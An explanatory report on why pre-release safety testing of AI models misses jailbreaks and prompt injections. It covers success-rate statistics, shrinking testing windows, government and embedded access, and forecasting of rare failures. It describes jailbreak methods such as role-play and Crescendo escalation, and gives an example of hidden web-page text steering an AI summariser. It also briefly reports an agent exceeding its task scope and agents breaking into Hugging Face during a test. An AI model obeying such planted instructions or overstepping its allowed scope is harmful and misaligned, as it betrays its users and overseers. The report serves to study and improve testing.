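# Why AI model testing before release can miss attacks

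## What is tested before an AI model is released, and what counts as a missed attack?

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before release. They measure what the model can do and check whether its safeguards hold up against someone who wants to misuse it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Pre-deployment testing is all of this work done before anyone other than the developer and its chosen testers can use the model. Outsiders still often find a working attack soon after launch, sometimes within days. Saying that the tests "missed" the attack can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of who tests what, and when.

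### One model, from late training to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 serves well as an example, because the company wrote up its testing at length. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dates from 9 July. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it trained and tested a model, and publishes at least some of the results.)

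Late in training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, which testers can try but which may differ from the version the public gets. Capability tests usually come early because they determine how strong the safeguards need to be. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Sol and Terra found software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but they could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. Based on such tests, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". Before deployment, a High system must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

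OpenAI's staff then tested how the models responded to harmful requests. They ran the content and jailbreak tests without the full set of production safeguards, so the scores measure only one layer of protection. In production, Sol and Terra also run with activation classifiers, which are programs that monitor the model's internal signals as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations as they happen or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

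Part of this work was a backtest, which runs a new model or safeguard on recorded attacks and traffic. OpenAI took old ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new last reply to each, and counted how many of these broke its content rules.

Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs play the attacker and search for failures, and the developer's engineers use the attacks that work to make fixes and test again. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used its own experts, external testers and an automated search for jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100-class chip. External testers can be security firms or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but they need the developer's consent. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

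The developer also makes the release decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time the developer decides, its own staff may already be using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes between research in closed environments, internal deployment and external deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

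Developers can also release a model to the public in steps. A beta release gives real users a system that the developer says it is still testing. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 fits that description, since OpenAI announced that it would keep testing during the preview while working toward broader availability.

After release, the work shifts to monitoring and patching. OpenAI says that it keeps its automated red-teaming running during deployment, and that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes it and tests again. A risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests a similar arrangement that includes real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report a flaw), threat intelligence and rapid response. These measures can reduce how long an attack keeps working, but they are not part of pre-deployment testing,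 and a later patch does not change what the tests found before release.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a theatre runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to reveal how a play ends. A visitor asks how the new thriller ends, and the chatbot refuses to say. The visitor then asks it to pretend to be a retired stagehand remembering closing night, and the chatbot names the murderer while playing that role.

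Attackers disguise harmful requests using role-play, coded language, unusual spellings and translation, according to a Business Standard explainer. The explainer also describes Crescendo, a technique from Microsoft's research in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and moves step by step toward the forbidden one. Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

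A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. If a technique worked for only one request, the developer could fix that case individually. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the threshold.

Prompt injection differs in that the user does nothing wrong. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a page of restaurant reviews. The page's code contains a line telling any AI reader to recommend the Blue Café, and the summary ends by recommending it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's aim, which is to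 elicit harmful knowledge in a jailbreak and to trigger malicious actions from a distance in a prompt injection.

The danger is greater when the model is an agent, a system that can send email, run code or spend money for its user. The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack such agents, with help from British and American government testers and several developers. Contestants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model.

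Usage varies a little. OpenAI calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection. It calls prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override instructions that rank above their own, which is closer to a jailbreak.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated rules about how many tries and conversation turns are allowed and how success is scored. The percentage is nearly meaningless without those rules, because the same system can score very well or very badly depending on them.

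The number of tries makes the most visible difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three rates for one model on one Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat took its figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, from the February 2026 system card. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison from July.

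| Model and setting | One try | More tries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 | VentureBeat |
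| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |

An attack's success rate over many tries has to be measured, because it can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one try. If each try were an independent draw with success probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that comes to 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the tries cannot have been independent draws with the same probability. Probably almost any attack works in some test scenarios while others take many tries, and the average doesn't show this variation.

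When an attack takes place over a conversation, the success rate also depends on what counts as one try. Suppose an attacker needs ten messages to break a model, as someone using Crescendo might. The success rate is 100% if the tester counts conversations, 10% if the tester counts messages, and 0% if the tester allows only one message. Real tests differ in what they count and how many messages they allow. In its jailbreak test for GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the simulated attacker probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. In its prompt injection tests with GPT-Red, an AI model that the company trained as an attacker, the attacker controlled one message, and OpenAI divided the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defending model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance of a break within one attempt and covers both single-turn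 and multi-turn attacks.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's average success rate with hidden instructions as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna, the smallest model, look safest. The order is reversed in the comparison that Schneier reproduces, where attackers with 15 tries broke Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. Neither set of numbers is the probability that a customer will suffer a breach, which also depends on how many people attack, what they try and what the system has permission to do.

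### When red-teaming finds nothing

A red team's report of no serious problems is harder to interpret than a low rate, which is at least reported with a number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues write that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. Earlier work shows that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Two red teams may reach different conclusions about the same model because results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model can use tools during the test. Some researchers question whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. Testers can adapt to the system they are testing, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark but also makes one exercise difficult to compare with another.

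The software developer Willison (2026) made a similar point about 6,000 failed injection attempts. He thought training against such attacks appeared to make them much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system where one success could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The 6,000 failures are much weaker evidence about more skilled attackers than about attackers like those who made the attempts.

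### Four kinds of miss

Some attacks that work after launch matter more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has published a first framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Business Standard, the rating considers which restricted capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. The rating does not cover how the attack got past the tests, for which there are four different explanations.

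Testers miss an *untested attack* because their test plan left out that attack or the whole class it belongs to. More time spent on the same plan would not have found it, so the remedy is to widen the plan. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rephrasings of harmful requests, such as a change of tense, got past safety training. A test set without such rephrasings would not reveal this weakness.

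An *under-tested attack* belongs to a class that testers did examine, but they stopped before they found it. For example, OpenAI began an automated search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 and planned to continue the search afterwards. If the search finds a jailbreak in its third month that was there all along, testers were looking for the right class of attack but didn't search long enough before release.

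Testers may also miss an attack because the version they tested, however thoroughly, differs from the one the attacker faces. This report calls that a *version mismatch*, where "version" means both the model and its configuration. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A good result on the website is therefore weak evidence of how safely the model will respond to a customer who connects directly. For an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capabilities at the highest. Both sets of tests could miss an attack that works only at high reasoning effort. Spending longer on the wrong configuration would not solve this problem,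 because testers need to test the configuration that is released.

The remaining case, an *accepted risk*, is hardly a failure of testing, because testers found the weakness and the developer released the model anyway, perhaps after a partial fix. In OpenAI's own card, Sol scores 0.910 out of 1 against known prompt injections in search and function-calling, so some attacks the company already knew about still worked. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted those later models' refusals after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance, and he considers the problem partly mitigated.

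Accepting such a weakness can be reasonable when other safeguards back up the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company relies on classifiers and offline detection to catch some of the rest. Judging whether that is good enough is part of the release decision, and further red-teaming cannot settle it.

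The four can look identical from outside. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A backtest, which runs old attacks against the new model, would have caught it. DeepSeek may not have run that test, which would make the jailbreak an untested attack, or it may have run it and released the model anyway, which would make it an accepted risk. Only DeepSeek's own test records could show which happened.

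## How much time and access do testers get, and who decides?

Testers who miss an attack because they stopped too early often had no say in when to stop. The developer decides when outsiders first get access to a new model and when to release it. The time between a tester's first access and the release decision is the testing window. The developer also decides how much outsiders can do in that window, including how many queries they can send, which version they can test and whether they can talk to the engineers who built it.

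### Days instead of months

The best-known complaint about short testing windows dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says that eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations. They contrasted this with GPT-4, released in 2023, which testers had for six months and in which they found concerning capabilities only after two. The sources said OpenAI was giving testers less than a week with o3, its upcoming model, and they blamed competition, especially from developers such as DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

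OpenAI had faced a similar report in 2024, when a source said the company had sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team ran the tests, according to Windows Central.

According to the 2025 account, it took two months to find something worrying in GPT-4, so a shorter testing window would probably have missed it. But two months on the calendar is not necessarily two months of work, and a team that has tested several models since then might find the same thing faster.

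OpenAI defended the shorter testing windows. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI also pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a program can run and score, such as trying a large collection of known jailbreaks. It was probably a better answer by 2026, when OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 also looked for new jailbreaks. But OpenAI ran that search itself, and the search did not give outside testers any extra days.

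Testers were still complaining in July 2026. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The people who spoke to the Financial Times remembered having months. If every testing window had already shrunk to days by April 2025, nobody could have gone from weeks to days a year later. Some windows may have grown again in between, but I'd guess it's more likely that different testers get very different amounts of time, given how many companies and testers there are.

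Testers can also do less in the same amount of time when their access is limited. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests it will accept. Suppose the connection allows 10,000 requests an hour, five teams share it equally, and one run of an agent task takes 500 requests. Each team can do four runs an hour, or 480 in five days of round-the-clock testing. That is eight runs for each of 60 tasks. If the developer changes a safeguard at the end of the fourth day, each team has 96 runs left to test the new version, fewer than two per task.

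Money also limits testing, since larger tests use more computing power and the hardest ones need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He would have to buy information about each one on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

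### What a short window removes first

Long tasks are hard to test when time is short. If an agent needs two days to work through an attack on a simulated company network, a tester with five days can watch it twice and has little time left to study what it did. Reading the records is slow too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They were investigating an incident, not testing a model before release, but a rushed tester faces the same choice.

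It is also hard to involve expert attackers in only a few days, because a developer has to find specialists, agree terms with them and give them time to learn how the system behaves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised to test for misuse such as biological weapons development, and these tests require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning (further training on specialised material). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them.

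A short window may leave time for one full round of tests, but a second round is harder to fit in. When testers find a jailbreak and engineers fix it, someone needs to check that the fix works against variations of the attack and hasn't weakened something else. If testers find the jailbreak on the last day, the developer can postpone the release, ship an unchecked fix or accept the risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That protects users from a published attack that still works, but it doesn't guarantee time for a fix before the model's release.

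### Who controls access

Outsiders usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he attributed both the short testing windows and the limited access to this dependence. A tester who publicly complains about a five-day window may not get to test the next model.

Government testers also depend on agreements. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

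President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that expanded the government's role by directing agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The government can have up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Mitchell notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that the signed order does not require licensing or pre-clearance.

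Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply. The framework might contain a firmer requirement, but the public can't check. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), who calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

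On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. Kelly reports that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. The company said that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg.

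The hold was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Even a temporary hold can use up a testing window. If American officials take three weeks and the release date doesn't move, British testers lose those three weeks.

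The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it did test GPT-6 Astra before release. But a request from one government was enough to put the institute's access in doubt, even though it is the best-funded public testing body.

Binding law does more to make developers test and document their work than to give outsiders time to test. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing under standardised protocols (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act concerns documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document under that law, describes how OpenAI assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Publishing such a document lets outsiders compare a company's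 conduct with its stated procedures, but it doesn't give them access to the model before release.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the Trump administration about their internal controls. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure even if that procedure allowed only four days for testing.

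### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Some outside testers now get weeks or months through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper study of risks that depend on a developer's internal systems and practices, which testers working through an external connection can't see. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

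On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had made a similar pledge and soon named Accenture as its evaluator, for at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which did not yet exist.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four organisations OpenAI chose. Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire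 analyses the internal workings of models during training.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

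Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

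Critics agree with that judgement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

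Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. If they are right, adding names to the approved list may not produce much candour.

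Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four assessors credible, but he notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes OpenAI acknowledging that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. This partly answers the objection, since it helps assessors who already suspect a problem, but others won't know whom to ask for. Von Arx made a similar point when she said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

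The programme's subject matter limits what it can show about attacks by outsiders more than its access rules do. The four assignments concern how models behave during training and internal use, and how well OpenAI monitors them. None involves searching for jailbreaks or prompt injections in a product about to launch. Four months with Apollo may reveal a lot about a model's tendency to evade oversight without giving red-teamers any more time before release.

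### Do the reported times show a trend?

The periods that testers, companies and journalists have reported range from days to half a year.

| Work | Who does it | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before release in 2023 | Staff and outside testers | Six months | JikGuard |
| o3, before release in 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Under a week | JikGuard |
| Unnamed models, 2026 | Some outside testers | Days, down from weeks | Axios |
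| Models covered by the June 2026 order | US government | Up to 30 days | BGR |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | METR and another nonprofit | Six days on site | Mother Jones |
| OpenAI's alignment evaluations, from December 2026 | Transluce | Six weeks | Transluce |
| OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo Research | Four months | Apollo Research |

Only the first three rows describe testing windows that testers actually had. The 30 days in the US order are a limit, and the last three rows describe work that isn't tied to a particular release. The first three rows fit the claim that windows have shrunk since 2023, but they are too few to establish a trend, and they rely on what testers told journalists. Testers are also more likely to contact a journalist about a four-day window than a six-week one.

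A developer could supply much better evidence by publishing the date each outside tester's access began and the date the company decided to release the model. It would also help to know how many queries the tester could make and whether the model changed between those dates.

### Releases that developers held back

Companies have held back or limited the release of some models. OpenAI decided against releasing its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to an ITPro headline and summary. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners at launch, amid concerns about security and safety.

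These decisions are evidence that competition does not force every model out on schedule regardless of what the tests find. OpenAI held back a flagship model while rivals were releasing theirs, even though such delays are expensive.

They are weaker evidence about the search for attacks. During ordinary internal work, a company can notice an agent exceeding its instructions without trying to provoke it. A jailbreak usually stays hidden until somebody looks for it, so a company could be willing to stop a release over a problem it has found and still allow too little time to look for jailbreaks. A pause doesn't necessarily help. When a company suspends testing along with the release, as both leaders described, testers gain time only if they can use the model again before it launches.

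## How does a shorter test turn into missed attacks?

In a shorter test, testers run fewer trials and spend fewer hours looking for attacks. How much they miss depends on how often attacks succeed and how long they take to find, and nobody knows either number for a new model. But testers can use simple probability to calculate how much they can rule out when they find no attacks, and how much less they can rule out after a shorter test.

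### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make *n* independent attack attempts on a model, each with the same unknown probability *p* of getting through, and the safeguards stop all of them. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, this result would be very unlikely, so the testers can rule out every value of *p* that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

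Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the safeguards fail in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1%. If people make 10 million similar attempts after launch, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 10,000 successful attacks. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but testers can't tell from 3,000 clean trials whether the model never fails or fails once in 5,000 attempts.

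Running fewer trials raises the bound proportionally. With a tenth of the time, the testers might run 300 trials, and the same clean result would allow a failure rate of 1%, or 100,000 successful attacks in 10 million attempts. In the earlier example of five teams sharing one connection, 480 clean runs would give each team a bound of about 0.6%. The 96 runs left after a late change to a safeguard, if also clean, would give a bound of about 3% for the new version.

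Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. At one trial per second, that is 35 days of continuous testing.

### Many tries at a small chance

An attacker usually needs only one success and can keep trying. If each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. In 3,000 tries, it is 95%. Someone with a script and a few accounts could make that many tries in an afternoon, unless account monitoring stops them.

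Real tries are often not independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. An average success rate of 0.1% can mean that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of working, or that one prompt in a thousand always works and the other 999 never do. In the second case, someone who sends one of the failing prompts 1,000 times never succeeds. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts chosen at random still has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who copies the working prompt from a forum succeeds on the first try.

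### Attackers don't sample at random

The rule of three also doesn't hold for the forum example, because it applies only to attempts that resemble the ones in the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 defeats the safeguards every time. Testers who try 3,000 random prompts will miss all such prompts 74% of the time. They will then correctly report that the failure rate for random prompts is probably below 0.1%, since it is 0.01%.

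If somebody finds one of the working prompts a week after launch and posts it, everyone who copies it succeeds. The failure rate among the prompts people actually send can then rise far above 0.1%, even though the model hasn't changed. Attackers can also get closer to a working prompt on their own, by dropping the attempts that are refused outright and varying the ones that get a partial answer.

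So the 3/*n* bound underestimates what attackers can do. It is more reliable for accidents, in which ordinary users get a harmful answer without looking for one, as long as the test prompts resemble what those users send.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Testers who record only whether each prompt succeeded lose information, because a prompt that almost worked counts the same as one that had no chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used that information to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

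A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one try. Measuring this directly means asking the same question many times. As a shortcut, most of their experiments instead used the probability that the model would write one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate.

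In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is roughly what to expect from the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest is roughly what to expect from the worst in 100. Jones and colleagues turn each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test.

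Extending the line gives the forecast. One query in *n* scores above −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, where *a* is negative. Inverting the formula for ψ converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tenth-worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst has 10^−4. Testers who asked each query once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the tenfold step from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line stays straight, every further tenfold step cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

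The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ) terms. This is the repeated-attempt formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, they had another model write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

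The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

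In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions, rather than calculating the probability of one fixed answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would work more than half the time. But sampling takes a lot of computation, and outside testers who see only a model's text would have to use it.

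A developer with a short window could learn much more from 1,000 queries this way than by noting that none produced a failure. The method can also help decide how to use the remaining time. When a red team had to choose between many queries from a cheap attacking model and fewer from a better one, choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was right more often overall. The forecast-based choices were right more often when the choice made a large difference.

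However, like the rule of three, the method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues write that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion means extending the line to a million times the size of the test, and a small error in its slope makes a large difference over that distance.

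### How long a search takes

Counting attempts makes sense for automated tests, but an expert might spend a day developing an attack and send only a few dozen messages. For expert testing, hours spent searching are a better measure of effort.

Suppose a red team needs 40 hours on average to find a particular attack, and that its chance of finding the attack in the next hour is the same however long it has already searched. The probability of finding the attack within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/40). A team that searches for 20 hours finds it 39% of the time. Searching for the average time of 40 hours raises that to only 63%, and searching for 160 hours raises it to 98%.

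A version of the rule of three applies to search time. If a team searches for *t* hours and finds nothing, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only attacks that would take less than about *t*/3 hours to find on average. After a 40-hour week with no findings, the team can rule out attacks that take up to 13 hours to find on average, but an attack that takes 20 hours on average could still exist.

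Most models probably have more than one weakness. If there are ten independent attacks and each takes 40 hours on average to find, a 20-hour search will leave about six for outsiders to find, while a 160-hour search has an 83% chance of finding all ten. A team that finds four attacks in 20 hours may rightly feel that it has done well, even though most of the attacks remain.

After launch, attacks are found faster because many more people are looking for them. Suppose 500 outsiders each spend four hours of the first weekend trying to break the model, and each is only a tenth as productive as the red team. Together they do the equivalent of 200 team-hours of work, which gives them a 99% chance of finding any given one of these attacks, compared with the testers' 39%.

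### Can automation and extra teams replace time?

OpenAI defended its short testing windows partly by pointing to automated tests. The memoryless model supports this argument, because the chance of finding an attack depends only on the total hours of searching. Eight teams that each search for 20 hours have the same 98% chance of finding the attack as one team that searches for four weeks, or 160 hours.

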